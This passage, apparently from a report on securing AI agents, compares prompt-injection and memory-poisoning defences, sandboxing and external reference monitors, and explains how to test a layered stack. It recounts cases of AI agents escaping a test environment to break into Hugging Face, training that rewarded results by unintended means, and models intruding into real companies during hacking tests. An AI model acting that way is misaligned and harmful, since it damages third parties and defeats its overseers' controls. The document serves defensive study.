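Utility under attack and attack success rate can both be high, because an agent may pay the right invoice and also obey the attacker. *CorrGRPO* (2026) reproduces the original results, in which GPT-4o had a clean utility of 69.0%, a utility under attack of 50.1% and an attack success rate of 47.7%. Attacks on a weaker model, Command R+, succeeded less than 1% of the time, but the model completed only about a quarter of the tasks with or without an attack. It may have lacked the skill to do what the attacker wanted.

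Wen and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare their own system, AgentSys, with earlier defences. These are some of their results with the model GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that failed | Clean utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 69.34% | 63.54% | 48.27% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 64.78% | 59.85% | 45.42% |
| ProtectAI | Detects and filters injected text | 93.16% | 40.64% | 23.98% |
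| PIGuard | Detects and filters injected text | 99.15% | 43.33% | 16.38% |
| Tool Filter | Offers only the tools a task needs | 91.66% | 61.53% | 50.72% |
| Progent | Enforces a permission policy | 92.83% | 63.42% | 47.04% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks departures from the plan | 98.71% | 58.48% | 47.91% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan and controls data flow | 100% | 29.97% | 33.39% |
| AgentSys | Reads untrusted text in isolated workers | 99.22% | 64.36% | 52.87% |

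ProtectAI's detector stopped most attacks but reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by more than a third. Spotlighting did worse than no defence on all three measures in Wen and colleagues' own figures, although they credit it with a limited improvement in security. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. It used 6.09 million tokens, compared with 3.25 million for AgentSys and 0.82 million for the undefended agent.

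Under attack, the agent completed only 16% of its tasks with PIGuard, compared with 48% with no defence, a drop that attack success rates don't measure. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the firm would therefore do better against the defended agent.

How much weight each kind of utility deserves depends on how often attacks occur. If *b* is the share of tasks that meet an attack, *U*₀ is clean utility and *U*₁ is utility under attack, the share of all tasks completed is

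(1 − *b*)*U*₀ + *bU*₁.

Tool Filter lowered clean utility by 2.0 points and raised utility under attack by 2.5, so it would increase the number of tasks completed only if more than about 45% of them were attacked. Few firms are attacked nearly that often, so such a defence has to be justified by the harm it prevents.

Wen and colleagues calculate a "defense quality" score by multiplying clean utility by the share of attacks that fail. The undefended agent scores 44, higher than agents defended by PIGuard (43), ProtectAI (38) or CaMeL (30). The score doesn't measure how much damage a successful attack would do, so a firm whose agent can access payroll would be unwise to rely on it when choosing a defense.

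### Why filters lose good work

The two detectors have low utility because, as *PIPETTE* (2026) points out, such detectors discard the whole of a flagged tool result, including the data the task needs. If a supplier's email contains both an invoice and a planted instruction, the office agent loses the invoice along with the instruction.

Wen and colleagues measured a similar effect by removing parts of AgentSys. The system normally strips instruction-like text from a tool result only after its validator has blocked a worker's action. When they stripped every tool result instead, attack success fell from 0.78% to 0.18%, but clean utility fell from 64.36% to 50.85%. In another version, a blocked action ended the subtask immediately, without cleaning the tool result and retrying. Clean utility was 57.66% in that version, so letting the worker recover from a block added nearly seven points.

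Extra processing can also introduce errors, even when it is meant to keep the useful data. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) found that asking a model to extract data from tool results and remove suspicious text led to more mistakes even without an attack. Defences that only repeated or emphasised the user's instructions did not cause this increase, but they stopped fewer attacks.

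*PIPETTE*'s own method trains the model to ignore the planted instruction while still using the data around it. The defence reduced clean utility by one task in 97 with Qwen3.6-27B, from 93.81% to 92.78%, and also by one task with GPT-OSS-20B. Utility fell more under attacks that adapted to the defence, from 97.5% to between 87.5% and 90% with Qwen.

### Newer models and harder tasks

One weakness of the AgentSys comparison is that Wen and colleagues were testing their own system against its rivals. Another is that they used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The 0.8-point gain in clean utility they report for AgentSys amounts to less than one task.

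*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced clean utility by a quarter to a half on every model, and CaMeL reduced it most on four of the five. The results for detectors and for CaMeL therefore don't depend on one old model.

DRIFT's results are less consistent. With GPT-4o-mini, it reduced utility by 5 points in Wen and colleagues' test but by 18 in Ma and colleagues' newer one, where the drop with Claude Haiku 4.5 was 25 points. The newer test used only three of AgentDojo's four settings, which may explain some of the difference. Progent and ROPE each reduced utility by at most 7 points, but Ma and some of the same colleagues developed ROPE, so its result needs an independent check. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a drop of 8.6 points for the interactive version of its own permission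 system with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so limits on an agent's authority can still make even a capable model noticeably less useful.

AgentDojo probably understates how much defences reduce an agent's usefulness. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. In the rest, a defence can hold the agent to its first plan without making it much less useful. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence can make the agent ignore all outside instructions with little effect on its usefulness.

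Their own benchmark has 60 tasks, all of which require replanning and include at least one helpful instruction, such as a login prompt on a checkout page. The tasks average 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Detectors such as ProtectAI and PIGuard drove utility close to zero because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. CaMeL, DRIFT and Tool Filter failed many tasks because they relied on the initial plan, and Progent had difficulty setting accurate permissions for a larger number of tools. Li had helped to build both PIGuard and DRIFT, so the team had no obvious motive to make existing defences look bad.

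Better detection can't resolve the conflict between security and usefulness when a user deliberately lets outside text decide what an agent does. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list stored online. On many such tasks, DRIFT and Progent allow only tools that read information, which stops an attacker from triggering a payment but also blocks any payment on the list. An employee who tells the office agent to "deal with whatever is in the inbox" would run into the same problem.

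### Four memory defences on harmless questions

Some defences protect an agent's long-term memory from planted facts. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured how much four of them impair an agent when nobody is attacking it. Sanitisation searches each message for typical attack phrases. A provenance check blocks messages that don't come from the user. An anomaly detector uses a model to judge whether each message looks suspicious. A reranker uses a model to decide whether to trust each of the ten memories retrieved for a question.

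The agent answered 255 questions about five long conversations, three times in each condition:

| Defence | Wrongly flagged | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | None | +0.7 points | 0% |
| Provenance check | None | +0.8 points | 0% |
| Anomaly detector | 0.4% of messages | +4.7 points | 1.5% |
| Reranker | 2.2% of memories | +0.6 points | 3.0% |
| All four | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of memories | +4.7 points | 4.5% |

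No defence detectably reduced accuracy, though the study could have missed a loss of one or two points. Bhowmik doesn't treat the 4.7-point gains as a benefit, because blocking one message changes which memories the agent saves afterwards. Chance variation was also large. Accuracy on one conversation was 9 points higher with the provenance check than without it, even though the check blocked nothing.

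Accuracy also didn't reflect how much information the reranker withheld. It removed at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. Its error rate of 2.2% per memory would have affected about 20% of questions if the errors had been independent, but they were more concentrated because the reranker often rejected the same memory repeatedly, 2.4 times on average.

A reviewer examined 50 of these rejections, and Bhowmik settled four uncertain cases. Only two of the 50 had any justification in the memory's content. Another 26 removed a memory relevant to the question, but a correct answer became wrong in only three of those cases, because the agent usually had other memories to draw on. A task that depends on one fact, such as a supplier's new account number, would be more vulnerable.

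Stacking the four defences added together their extra token use but did not reduce accuracy. Two of the four never flagged anything, so this was effectively a stack of two, and filters that flag more might interfere with each other more. Stacking did cause one bug during development. Each defence wrapped the next, but the reranker was written to access the memory store directly, so it failed on every question. The bug was easy to notice because the program raised an error, and Bhowmik fixed it before the reported runs. If the reranker had silently returned no memories, stacking would have seemed to make the agent much less useful.

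An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later discovered that the agent had used a different model with the reranker than in the undefended test. Changing the model accounted for 2.9 points of the loss, and the remaining 1.5 could easily be due to chance.

### Labels that spread

In information-flow control, labels can only become stricter as a task goes on, so the software may end up blocking actions that don't involve sensitive data. Security researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how much a firm could reduce label creep by dividing the work among several agents.

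The simulation used no language model. It generated random tasks, mostly of 20 tool calls, and assigned the calls to agents in different arrangements. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, which spread whenever one agent passed information to another. The measure of lost utility was

*L* = sensitive tool calls / all tool calls,

where a call counts as sensitive if it introduces the label or runs after its agent has acquired it.

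How the agents were arranged made a modest difference. With five working agents and four calls that introduced the label, a star, in which a central coordinator relays information, lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal arrangement, a hierarchy about 4 more, and a ring about 3 more. In a star, the coordinator acquires the label and passes it to agents that never needed the sensitive data. A mesh, in which every agent can contact every other, matched the ideal because information went straight to the agent that needed it.

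Adding agents reduced the loss further, but it also created more connections to monitor. A mesh of 5 agents has 10 connections, and a mesh of 20 has 190. Random networks with far fewer connections performed nearly as well as the mesh. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped in every arrangement. For example, the office agent's owner could have one agent handle payroll and another read suppliers' emails.

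These designs can't help when a task needs both kinds of data, such as checking a contractor's invoice against the payroll. Even the ideal arrangement left many calls with the sensitive label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that firms also need declassification, the deliberate relaxing of a label under controlled conditions. For example, the software might treat an invoice amount as trusted once the amount matches a purchase order. Each such rule restores some usefulness but adds another place where a mistake could leak data.

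The simulation shows how labels spread, but not how many tasks would fail. A policy may still permit a sensitive call, so the real loss could be much smaller than *L*.

### Whether containment allows more freedom

A safeguard might make up for the usefulness it takes away if it lets the firm trust the agent with more work. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents sandboxing as a way to make Claude Code "more secure and autonomous". If a sandbox confines any damage to one folder, the user doesn't have to approve every command that runs there.

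Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. It also supplies a container in which Claude Code can run unattended, and notes that a company can deploy an agent much more widely if the agent can only read a database than if it can change live data. Anthropic's developers now routinely give agents enough access to take down an internal service, which the company says it would have rejected a year earlier. It attributes this change to better models and other safeguards as well as containment.

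The 84% figure is good evidence of saved time, but it doesn't show that users completed more work. It also compares the sandbox with permission prompts, another safeguard, rather than with an unguarded agent. Users were already approving nearly all prompts, so the sandbox mostly removed a delay before actions they would have approved anyway.

Containment has made some of Anthropic's other products less useful. Code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers has no access to the user's files and no permanent workspace, which limits both the damage it can do and its usefulness. In Cowork, the desktop agent, everything originally ran inside a virtual machine, so when the machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside so that it could still respond and help fix the fault. It also moved out the local tool servers, which had been hard to audit and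 tended to break when the machine updated. Business customers also couldn't use their security software to monitor activity inside the virtual machine. They can collect logs afterwards, but that doesn't replace live monitoring.

Giving an agent extra freedom is also dangerous if that freedom goes beyond what the sandbox covers. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but its file tools and outside tool servers still run directly on the user's computer. If the user stops supervising the agent because the sandbox is on, those tools run without either safeguard.

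AgentSys offers some evidence that isolation can help an agent directly. On tasks that took more than three tool calls, it completed about five more of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than the undefended agent. Wen and colleagues attribute the gain to a shorter context, since the main agent no longer has to read long tool results. But AgentSys also completed four or five fewer of the shorter tasks, so any benefit may be limited to long ones.

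Containment would give the office agent more freedom mainly in work that stays inside the sandbox. The agent could sort invoices and draft replies overnight without supervision, because the employee could discard the results in the morning. A payment takes effect outside the sandbox, so the firm would still need a payment limit and some way to check the payee.

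## Which level should carry the weight, and what the levels can tell each other

If an email tells the office agent to send a supplier's payment to a stranger, the model can ignore the instruction or the payment software can refuse to pay the stranger's account. A firm can use both safeguards, but it has to decide which one to rely on when they disagree or one fails. Many security researchers want software outside the model to make the final decision. Others argue that only a model can understand enough of the situation to judge it.

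### The case for authorisation outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, agrees with Pirch and colleagues that software outside the model should enforce the rules. The argument has four steps:

1. A model's behaviour varies between runs. Even if its output is repeatable, an attacker can change the output by changing the input.
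2. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model that has to infer what the user authorised will sometimes get it wrong.
3. Persistent attackers have repeatedly beaten defences that rely on the model, first in image recognition and later in language models.
4. A check that does not depend on the model's interpretation should therefore authorise each protected action before it runs.

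Security engineers call such a check a reference monitor. It compares each requested action with an explicit policy and, like any limit, works only if the agent can't tamper with or bypass it.

The argument holds even if the model isn't malicious. A payment limit works the same way whether the model has followed a planted instruction or misread an invoice, and it keeps working when the provider replaces the model. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* adds that safety rules in the agent's own software often rest on assumptions about model behavior, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve. NVIDIA has an interest in that conclusion because it develops software that enforces limits from outside the agent.

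The third step is the most open to dispute, because recent models resist far more attacks than earlier ones did. But the conclusion holds even if models fail only rarely. An attacker who can send thousands of emails may eventually get one past a model that almost always resists, and a single large payment may be all the attacker needs.

The position paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents. It finds that information went somewhere it should not have in all eleven, and its summary table lists excessive access as a factor in six. This shows that the old principles apply to agents, but not how many attacks a working system would stop, because the analysis starts with attacks that succeeded and then identifies what could have prevented them.

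One of the eleven cases also supports the other side. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one. An attacker used a planted instruction to leak secrets through that command, which the software ran without asking for approval, exactly as its rules specified.

### The case for the model's judgment

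Rules such as "never commit secrets" and "do not share sensitive data" depend on meaning, which fixed patterns can't judge. A salary figure may be fine in an email to the finance director but a serious leak in an email to a supplier. A list of permitted recipients handles those two cases, but not a contractor's request for a copy of his own payment record.

Suppose *P* is the set of actions a policy permits, *H* is the set that would be harmful in the current situation, and *L* is the set of legitimate actions the task needs. Perfect enforcement keeps the agent inside *P*, but two problems remain:

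- harmful actions that the policy permits, *P* ∩ *H*;
- legitimate actions that it forbids, *L* \ *P*.

Narrowing *P* can only shrink the first set and enlarge the second. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the first effect as an advantage of explicit policies, which a firm can tighten without undoing earlier restrictions. The second effect is the loss of usefulness seen in tests of CaMeL. Keeping both sets small takes judgment about the particular task.

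Someone also has to write the policy. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs once. An agent gets a new job whenever a user types a request, and it may discover halfway through that it needs another file or tool. No firm can write a policy by hand for every request, and if a model writes it, the guarantee depends on a model again.

The position paper acknowledges this problem and proposes software that translates ordinary language into a formal policy and verifies that the two versions agree on every decision the agent might face. But ordinary language is ambiguous, so any automatic test of that agreement can also be wrong. The paper lists this as an open research problem, so that part of its proposal does not exist yet.

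Asking a person to settle the difficult cases has drawbacks too. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the monitoring company Coralogix, argues for enforcement outside the model. But he says that requiring approval for every action on live systems makes agents nearly useless in an emergency, because they cannot even run routine diagnostics. He recommends letting agents read approved data freely and reserving human approval for changes that are irreversible or could do widespread damage.

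Another objection is that limits may fail against the most capable agents, which can search for weaknesses in whatever confines them. Once an agent finds a gap, its own restraint may be the only protection left. This is why it matters that Anthropic's models improved in a deliberately weakened sandbox.

### What each side accepts

The two positions are closer than they first appear. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that safeguards in the model can stop many attacks, and that controls outside the model cost money, slow the agent down and make it less useful. It also allows models to interpret requests and plan the work, provided that something else authorises protected actions.

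AI developers don't rely on training alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed in ways earlier tests had not covered. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI improved the model's training, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control.

The remaining dispute is about whether a model's judgment should ever be the last check before a serious action. The answer depends on which fact decides the case:

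| Question about the office agent | Deciding fact | Level that should carry the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Is this payment within the employee's limit? | The current limit in the payment system | Agent |
| Does this account belong to the supplier? | The supplier register | Agent |
| Is the employee openly asking for help with fraud? | The meaning of the request | Model |
| Are many firms suddenly paying the same new account? | Payment records from several firms | Ecosystem |

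The systems researchers have the better argument in the first two rows. A payment limit is a number that software can look up, so there is no reason to accept even a rare mistake by a model. Their argument is weaker in the third row. They let an authorised user, administrator or developer set the policy, and an employee who pays a false invoice within his own limit may not violate it.

Some decisions can't be assigned to one level because the facts needed to make them are split between levels. For example, a provider may see a suspicious request without knowing that it is part of a security test the firm approved.

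### Combining evidence from different levels

In a simple stack, each layer decides using only its own evidence. If two layers each have weak evidence that a payment is fraudulent, both may let it through. They could catch it if one passed its evidence to the other.

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is harmful. The provider's activation probe gives a mild warning 20 times as often for harmful payments as for harmless ones. The firm's software knows that the account is new, which is also 20 times as common among harmful payments. If the two signs are independent among harmful payments and among harmless ones, the odds of harm are

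odds after = odds before × *R*₁ × *R*₂,

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two ratios.

| Evidence available | Chance that the payment is harmful |
|---|---|
| Neither sign considered | 0.1% |
| One sign | About 2% |
| Both signs | About 29% |

If the firm escalates payments with at least a 10% chance of harm, two separate checks would both let this payment through, but a single check that had both signs would escalate it. Combining the signs would help less if they overlapped, for instance because the probe was also reacting to the new account number.

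Evidence from another level can also show that flagged activity was legitimate. For example, the provider might flag a break-in to a server, and the firm's records might show that the server's owner had agreed to it.

When levels share evidence, attackers could try to forge reassuring messages. NVIDIA therefore recommends using risk signals only to reduce an agent's authority. A warning from the provider could make the office agent's payments wait for approval, but the absence of a warning should not raise its payment limit. Proof that a security test is authorised should come from the firm's records, never from the agent under suspicion.

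### OpenAI's signals and Snowflake's detector

OpenAI and Snowflake have begun to connect the provider's evidence with the customer's. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews OpenAI's part, Private Safety Processing, which is for business customers who don't want OpenAI to keep their prompts and replies. OpenAI's earlier safeguards for these customers examined each interaction separately, so they could miss a harmful task split across several interactions.

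The new system works as follows:

1. The customer keeps the content on infrastructure it controls, or OpenAI stores it in encrypted form and the customer holds the keys.
2. Automated software looks for patterns across related interactions.
3. If it finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category and severity.
4. The customer investigates, and can choose to send OpenAI more information, for example to appeal against a restriction.

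Snowflake contributes its detector, a cascade that reads whole records of agent activity. The second stage also uses context, such as the user's role and the limits of an authorised test. Snowflake says the detector can also use OpenAI's signals as context. A security team could then check a warning about the conversation against what the agent did inside the company and whether it had permission.

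Snowflake's trials show how much context can change a detector's results. In about 6,000 sessions in which staff tested security by attacking systems, the detector first found potentially risky activity by every user. After it took account of what the testers had permission to do, it issued no alerts. That is the right result if all the testers stayed within their permissions, but the trial does not show whether the detector would have caught one who exceeded them.

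In a separate trial on about 12,000 records from ordinary engineering staff, the detector flagged three people. One was a real case in which an agent had ended a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by software development that resembled network mapping. Snowflake now runs the detector on about 18,000 internal records a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36.

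These results come from Snowflake, the customer, which expects OpenAI's signals to make the detector more effective but has not published results with and without them. Snowflake also helped OpenAI design the system, so its confidence is weak evidence. A useful trial would count how many harmful sessions the detector caught, and how many harmless ones it flagged, only because of a signal.

### What blocks the exchange

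#### Privacy

A provider that keeps conversations has more evidence, but many firms have promised their clients not to let a third party keep those clients' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan with Anthropic's rule at the time that business customers accept 30 days of retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic has since announced an alternative that keeps the data on the customer's side.

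OpenAI's design protects the content by giving OpenAI only a category and a severity. From those, OpenAI can't tell whether a customer was breaking into a stranger's server or testing its own. The customer can explain, and an honest one has good reason to. But a company committing fraud will not investigate its own alerts, so OpenAI would have to act on the category and severity alone.

The design also gives customers more work. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, customers who combine zero retention with Private Safety Processing must set up their own storage and meet other technical and operational requirements. That may be much harder for a ten-person firm with one office agent than for Snowflake.

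#### Liability

A firm that ignores a warning may find it harder to deny responsibility later. A provider that wrongly warns a bank about a customer may have to pay for the business the customer loses. Both have a reason to share as little as possible, even when sharing would prevent harm. Legal protection for warnings made in good faith would help, though it would also leave people with less recourse against careless accusations.

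#### Incompatible formats

One company may rate an event "high severity" while another treats it as routine. Even with a common scale, the parties need a way to tell that they are discussing the same event. A provider may identify it by a customer account and a session, the firm by an employee and a task, and the bank by a payment number. Nobody can join these records automatically unless all three share an identifier. The signed credentials proposed for agent identity could provide one.

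NVIDIA points to the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange, a framework for learning from incidents and near misses that could help companies describe past failures in the same way. Deciding on a pending payment also requires a signal within seconds.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, different parties held different parts of the evidence. OpenAI was measuring how well two models could find and exploit security weaknesses. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it drove most of the attack.

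For these evaluations, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that its products use to block dangerous cybersecurity work, because they would have prevented it from measuring the models' full ability. Its technical report says the agents also lacked the instructions and automatic action review that OpenAI uses in its products. Diario TI's article *OpenAI* adds that the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active. The evaluations therefore relied almost entirely on containment for safety.

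The models' training may even have made things worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found cases where training had rewarded agents for getting results by unintended means. A model-level safeguard that developers count on can thus be absent in practice or encourage the behavior it was meant to prevent.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's report gives this sequence of warnings and responses:

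| Date | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual network activity | Staff traced it to an evaluation and decided that they didn't need to stop the run |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert after an internal service failed | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control, and took the service offline; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
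| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual account activity | Staff investigated, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere | The two companies compared records, and OpenAI began to contain the agents |

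The first two rows show that detection alone was not enough. OpenAI's tools raised alerts two weeks and six days before the break-in began, and staff investigated both. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize how significant the agents' actions were. OpenAI has since set rules for who must respond to such alerts and when they should pause the activity.

The last row shows how exchanging evidence can help identify an event. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, because its investigators knew an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI knew what its agents had been doing inside its own network, and Hugging Face knew what had happened to its systems, but neither could identify the whole event until people at both companies compared the details four days after the public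 disclosure.

An agent identity would probably not have shortened the search much, because agents that use other people's credentials don't present their own. A quick channel for comparing stolen credentials and server names might have shortened it. The channel could not have prevented the first intrusion, but it might have led OpenAI to stop its agents sooner.

#### What the missing safeguards might have done

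OpenAI tested some of the missing safeguards afterwards. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and agent software from its Codex product could cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tried. In October 2026, OpenAI also reported that when it ran its expanded monitoring on the recorded activity, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape. Diario TI describes this result as the company's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation.

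These results suggest that the absent layers mattered, but all the results are OpenAI's own. Flagging an action in a record is also easier than stopping a live agent, which can respond to a block by trying something else. OpenAI says its product classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on the evaluation as unsafe. But the company had assigned that work as a hacking exercise, so the result does not show that the classifiers could distinguish authorised hacking from the attack on Hugging Face.

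Both sides of the security dispute can cite the incident. Those who doubt containment can point out that capable agents escaped an environment built by a company with large resources. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the environment broke the principles the paper recommends, because the agents had more access than their work required and some routes to the internet were not adequately checked.

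That reply is partly right, but if every escape counts as a faulty implementation, no escape can count as evidence against the principle. The practical question is whether companies can build and maintain containment that meets the conditions. The position paper acknowledges that this is difficult when the environment relies on large, general-purpose services. OpenAI has responded with more containment as well as better monitoring and training, and now requires high-risk code to run in separate virtual machines with two independent layers of network control.

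### Gemini's late stop

A test of Google's Gemini is an example of a model's judgment working after containment failed. In May 2026, the security company Irregular tested the model's hacking skills on a fictional company. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and someone had accidentally left internet access on. Gemini entered the protected systems of three real companies in separate runs. Google says the model stopped each time once it recognised the company was real.

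Google treats this as a success for training and says the model "acted appropriately." Assaraf emphasises the missing safeguards outside the model, including network isolation and a list of permitted targets. The model's restraint may have prevented further damage, but it came after the model had gained unauthorised access to three companies. Blocking internet access would have prevented all three intrusions without relying on the model to recognise anything.

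One model's restraint also doesn't show that another model will stop. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude did not stop in similar tests run by Irregular, even after realising it was accessing real companies. Three stops by one model, known mainly from its developer's account, are too few to estimate how often a model would notice such a mistake.

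The Hugging Face and Gemini incidents both happened in tests where important layers were off or missing. They show how damaging those gaps can be, but we can't use them to estimate a complete stack's miss rate or determine which layer would have stopped the agents first. They are also weak evidence about ordinary office work, because in both cases the developers had told the agents to hack something.

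Gemini recognized that it had reached real companies, but this useful evidence was slow to get to the people who needed it. Irregular informed Google only at the end of July, about two months after the test. Google notified the three companies and the federal authorities, but didn't tell the public until September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about the incidents. Google said disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no harm. Other companies running similar tests could have used the warning to check their own internet access.

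## How to evaluate a layered design

A firm has to run the same harmful and harmless cases through its whole stack of safeguards, and through parts of it, to estimate how often the stack fails.

Researchers rarely test even single safeguards so directly. *Agents of Chaos*, which reviews 98 sources, lists 660 pairs of attacks and safeguards that at least one source links. For 382 of the pairs, more than half, the sources contain no test of the safeguard against the attack. Among the other 278, the reviewers rated the protection strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139. These ratings may be too low, because researchers presenting a new attack have a reason to test it on defences it can beat.

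### Official guidance

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out five steps for developers who want to prevent misuse of their models:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the claim assumes.
2. List the safeguards, including any that keep people off the system and any that keep the other safeguards working over time.
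3. Collect evidence, and have outsiders gather it or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

The steps also suit a firm's agent, although AISI wrote them for developers of frontier models and for harm caused by users. Other guidance leaves gaps. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice guide for AI evaluations, excludes both safeguard testing and agent evaluations. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is meant to make benchmark results valid, transparent and reproducible, but it covers language models in general. In a request for information (Federal Register, 2026), NIST said that the responses may inform guidelines on measuring the security of agents. For now, the owner of the office agent has to assemble a plan from several documents.

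### Harms and attackers

The plan should start with requirements that a test could show the agent failing. "The agent must handle payments safely" is too vague. The office agent needs at least one requirement for each source of harm:

| Source of harm | What the attacker can do | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest employee | Give the agent tasks and approve payments within his limit | The agent pays no invoice without a delivery record |
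| Stranger | Send any number of emails and attachments | No email can change a payee or make the agent send out a file |
| Overstepping | Nothing, because there is no attacker | The agent pays and deletes only what the employee asked for |

Each requirement also needs an acceptable failure rate, which determines how many cases the firm has to run. If a stack passes *n* independent cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To support a claim of less than 1%, the firm needs about 300 cases with no failures, separately for each requirement.

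### Harmful cases and their harmless twins

Every harmful test case should have a harmless counterpart that differs only in what makes the original harmful. For example, if a fraudster sends an email announcing a supplier's new bank account, the counterpart is the same email from the real supplier. A stack that blocks both emails has not detected the fraud, but it would get a perfect score if the test included only the fraudulent one.

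Someone who did not write the cases should relabel them without seeing the first labels. For one of Yang's three collections, an outside annotator did this with 224 cases and disagreed about 31, which the team dropped. Dropping them makes the remaining labels more reliable but also makes the collection easier than real work, so a firm would do better to keep disputed cases and report them separately.

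The input to the safeguards must not include notes that give away the answer. Many of Yang's cases came with a human-written description, and 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a telltale word. Without the descriptions, a DeepSeek judge missed seven of the 87 harmful actions in one collection. It missed none when the descriptions were included.

Some test cases should also span more than one session. In *Agents of Chaos*, 31 of 34 attacks on an agent's memory or stored documents take effect only when the agent later retrieves the planted material. A test that wipes the agent's memory after every case would never trigger them.

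Any fixed test set overstates protection against attackers who adapt, which is why NIST recommends adaptive evaluations of agents.

### Which parts of the stack to run

With *n* layers, the firm should run the bare agent, each layer alone, the full stack, and the full stack with each layer removed in turn. That makes 2*n* + 2 configurations. If the office agent has three layers (a rule that checks accounts against the supplier register, a judge and a payment limit), the eight configurations cover every possible combination. With five layers, the firm would run 12 of the 32 possible combinations.

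The results below are invented. The firm has run 300 harmful cases and 300 legitimate tasks in each configuration:

| Configuration | Cases that ended in harm | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Bare agent | 90 | 276 |
| Account rule only | 40 | 270 |
| Judge only | 30 | 264 |
| Payment limit only | 75 | 273 |
| Full stack | 12 | 255 |
| Full stack without the account rule | 24 | 261 |
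| Full stack without the judge | 33 | 267 |
| Full stack without the payment limit | 12 | 258 |

The full stack let through 12 of 300 harmful cases, or 4%. But the model avoided harm in 210 cases on its own, so the three added layers let through 12 of the remaining 90, or 13%. The 4% figure is better for comparing whole agents, while the 13% figure is better for judging the added layers. Evaluators should report both, or at least specify which one they are reporting.

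The firm can't switch off its provider's classifiers, so its "bare agent" includes them. Only the provider can show what the model does without them.

#### Intervals

With 12 failures in 300 cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3% to 6.9%. Without the account rule, the rate is 8%, with an interval from 5.4% to 11.6%. The two intervals overlap, but comparing the results case by case is a more sensitive test of whether the rule helps. If 12 cases ended in harm only without the rule, and none ended in harm only with it, a split that favourable to the rule would occur by chance about once in 4,000 times.

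Repeated runs of one case do not count as new cases. Fifteen cases run 20 times each give 300 results, but those results show little about how the design would handle a different case. NIST has published statistical models that often measure this uncertainty more precisely than the usual methods. It demonstrated them on question-and-answer benchmarks, so a firm would need to adapt them to agents.

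The firm should use the same runs to record the typical and longest delays, the cost per task and the minutes people spend on reviews. It should also break the results down by type of task, as NIST suggests for attacks, because an attack success rate of 2% across all tasks could hide a rate of 20% on payments.

#### Testing the parts separately

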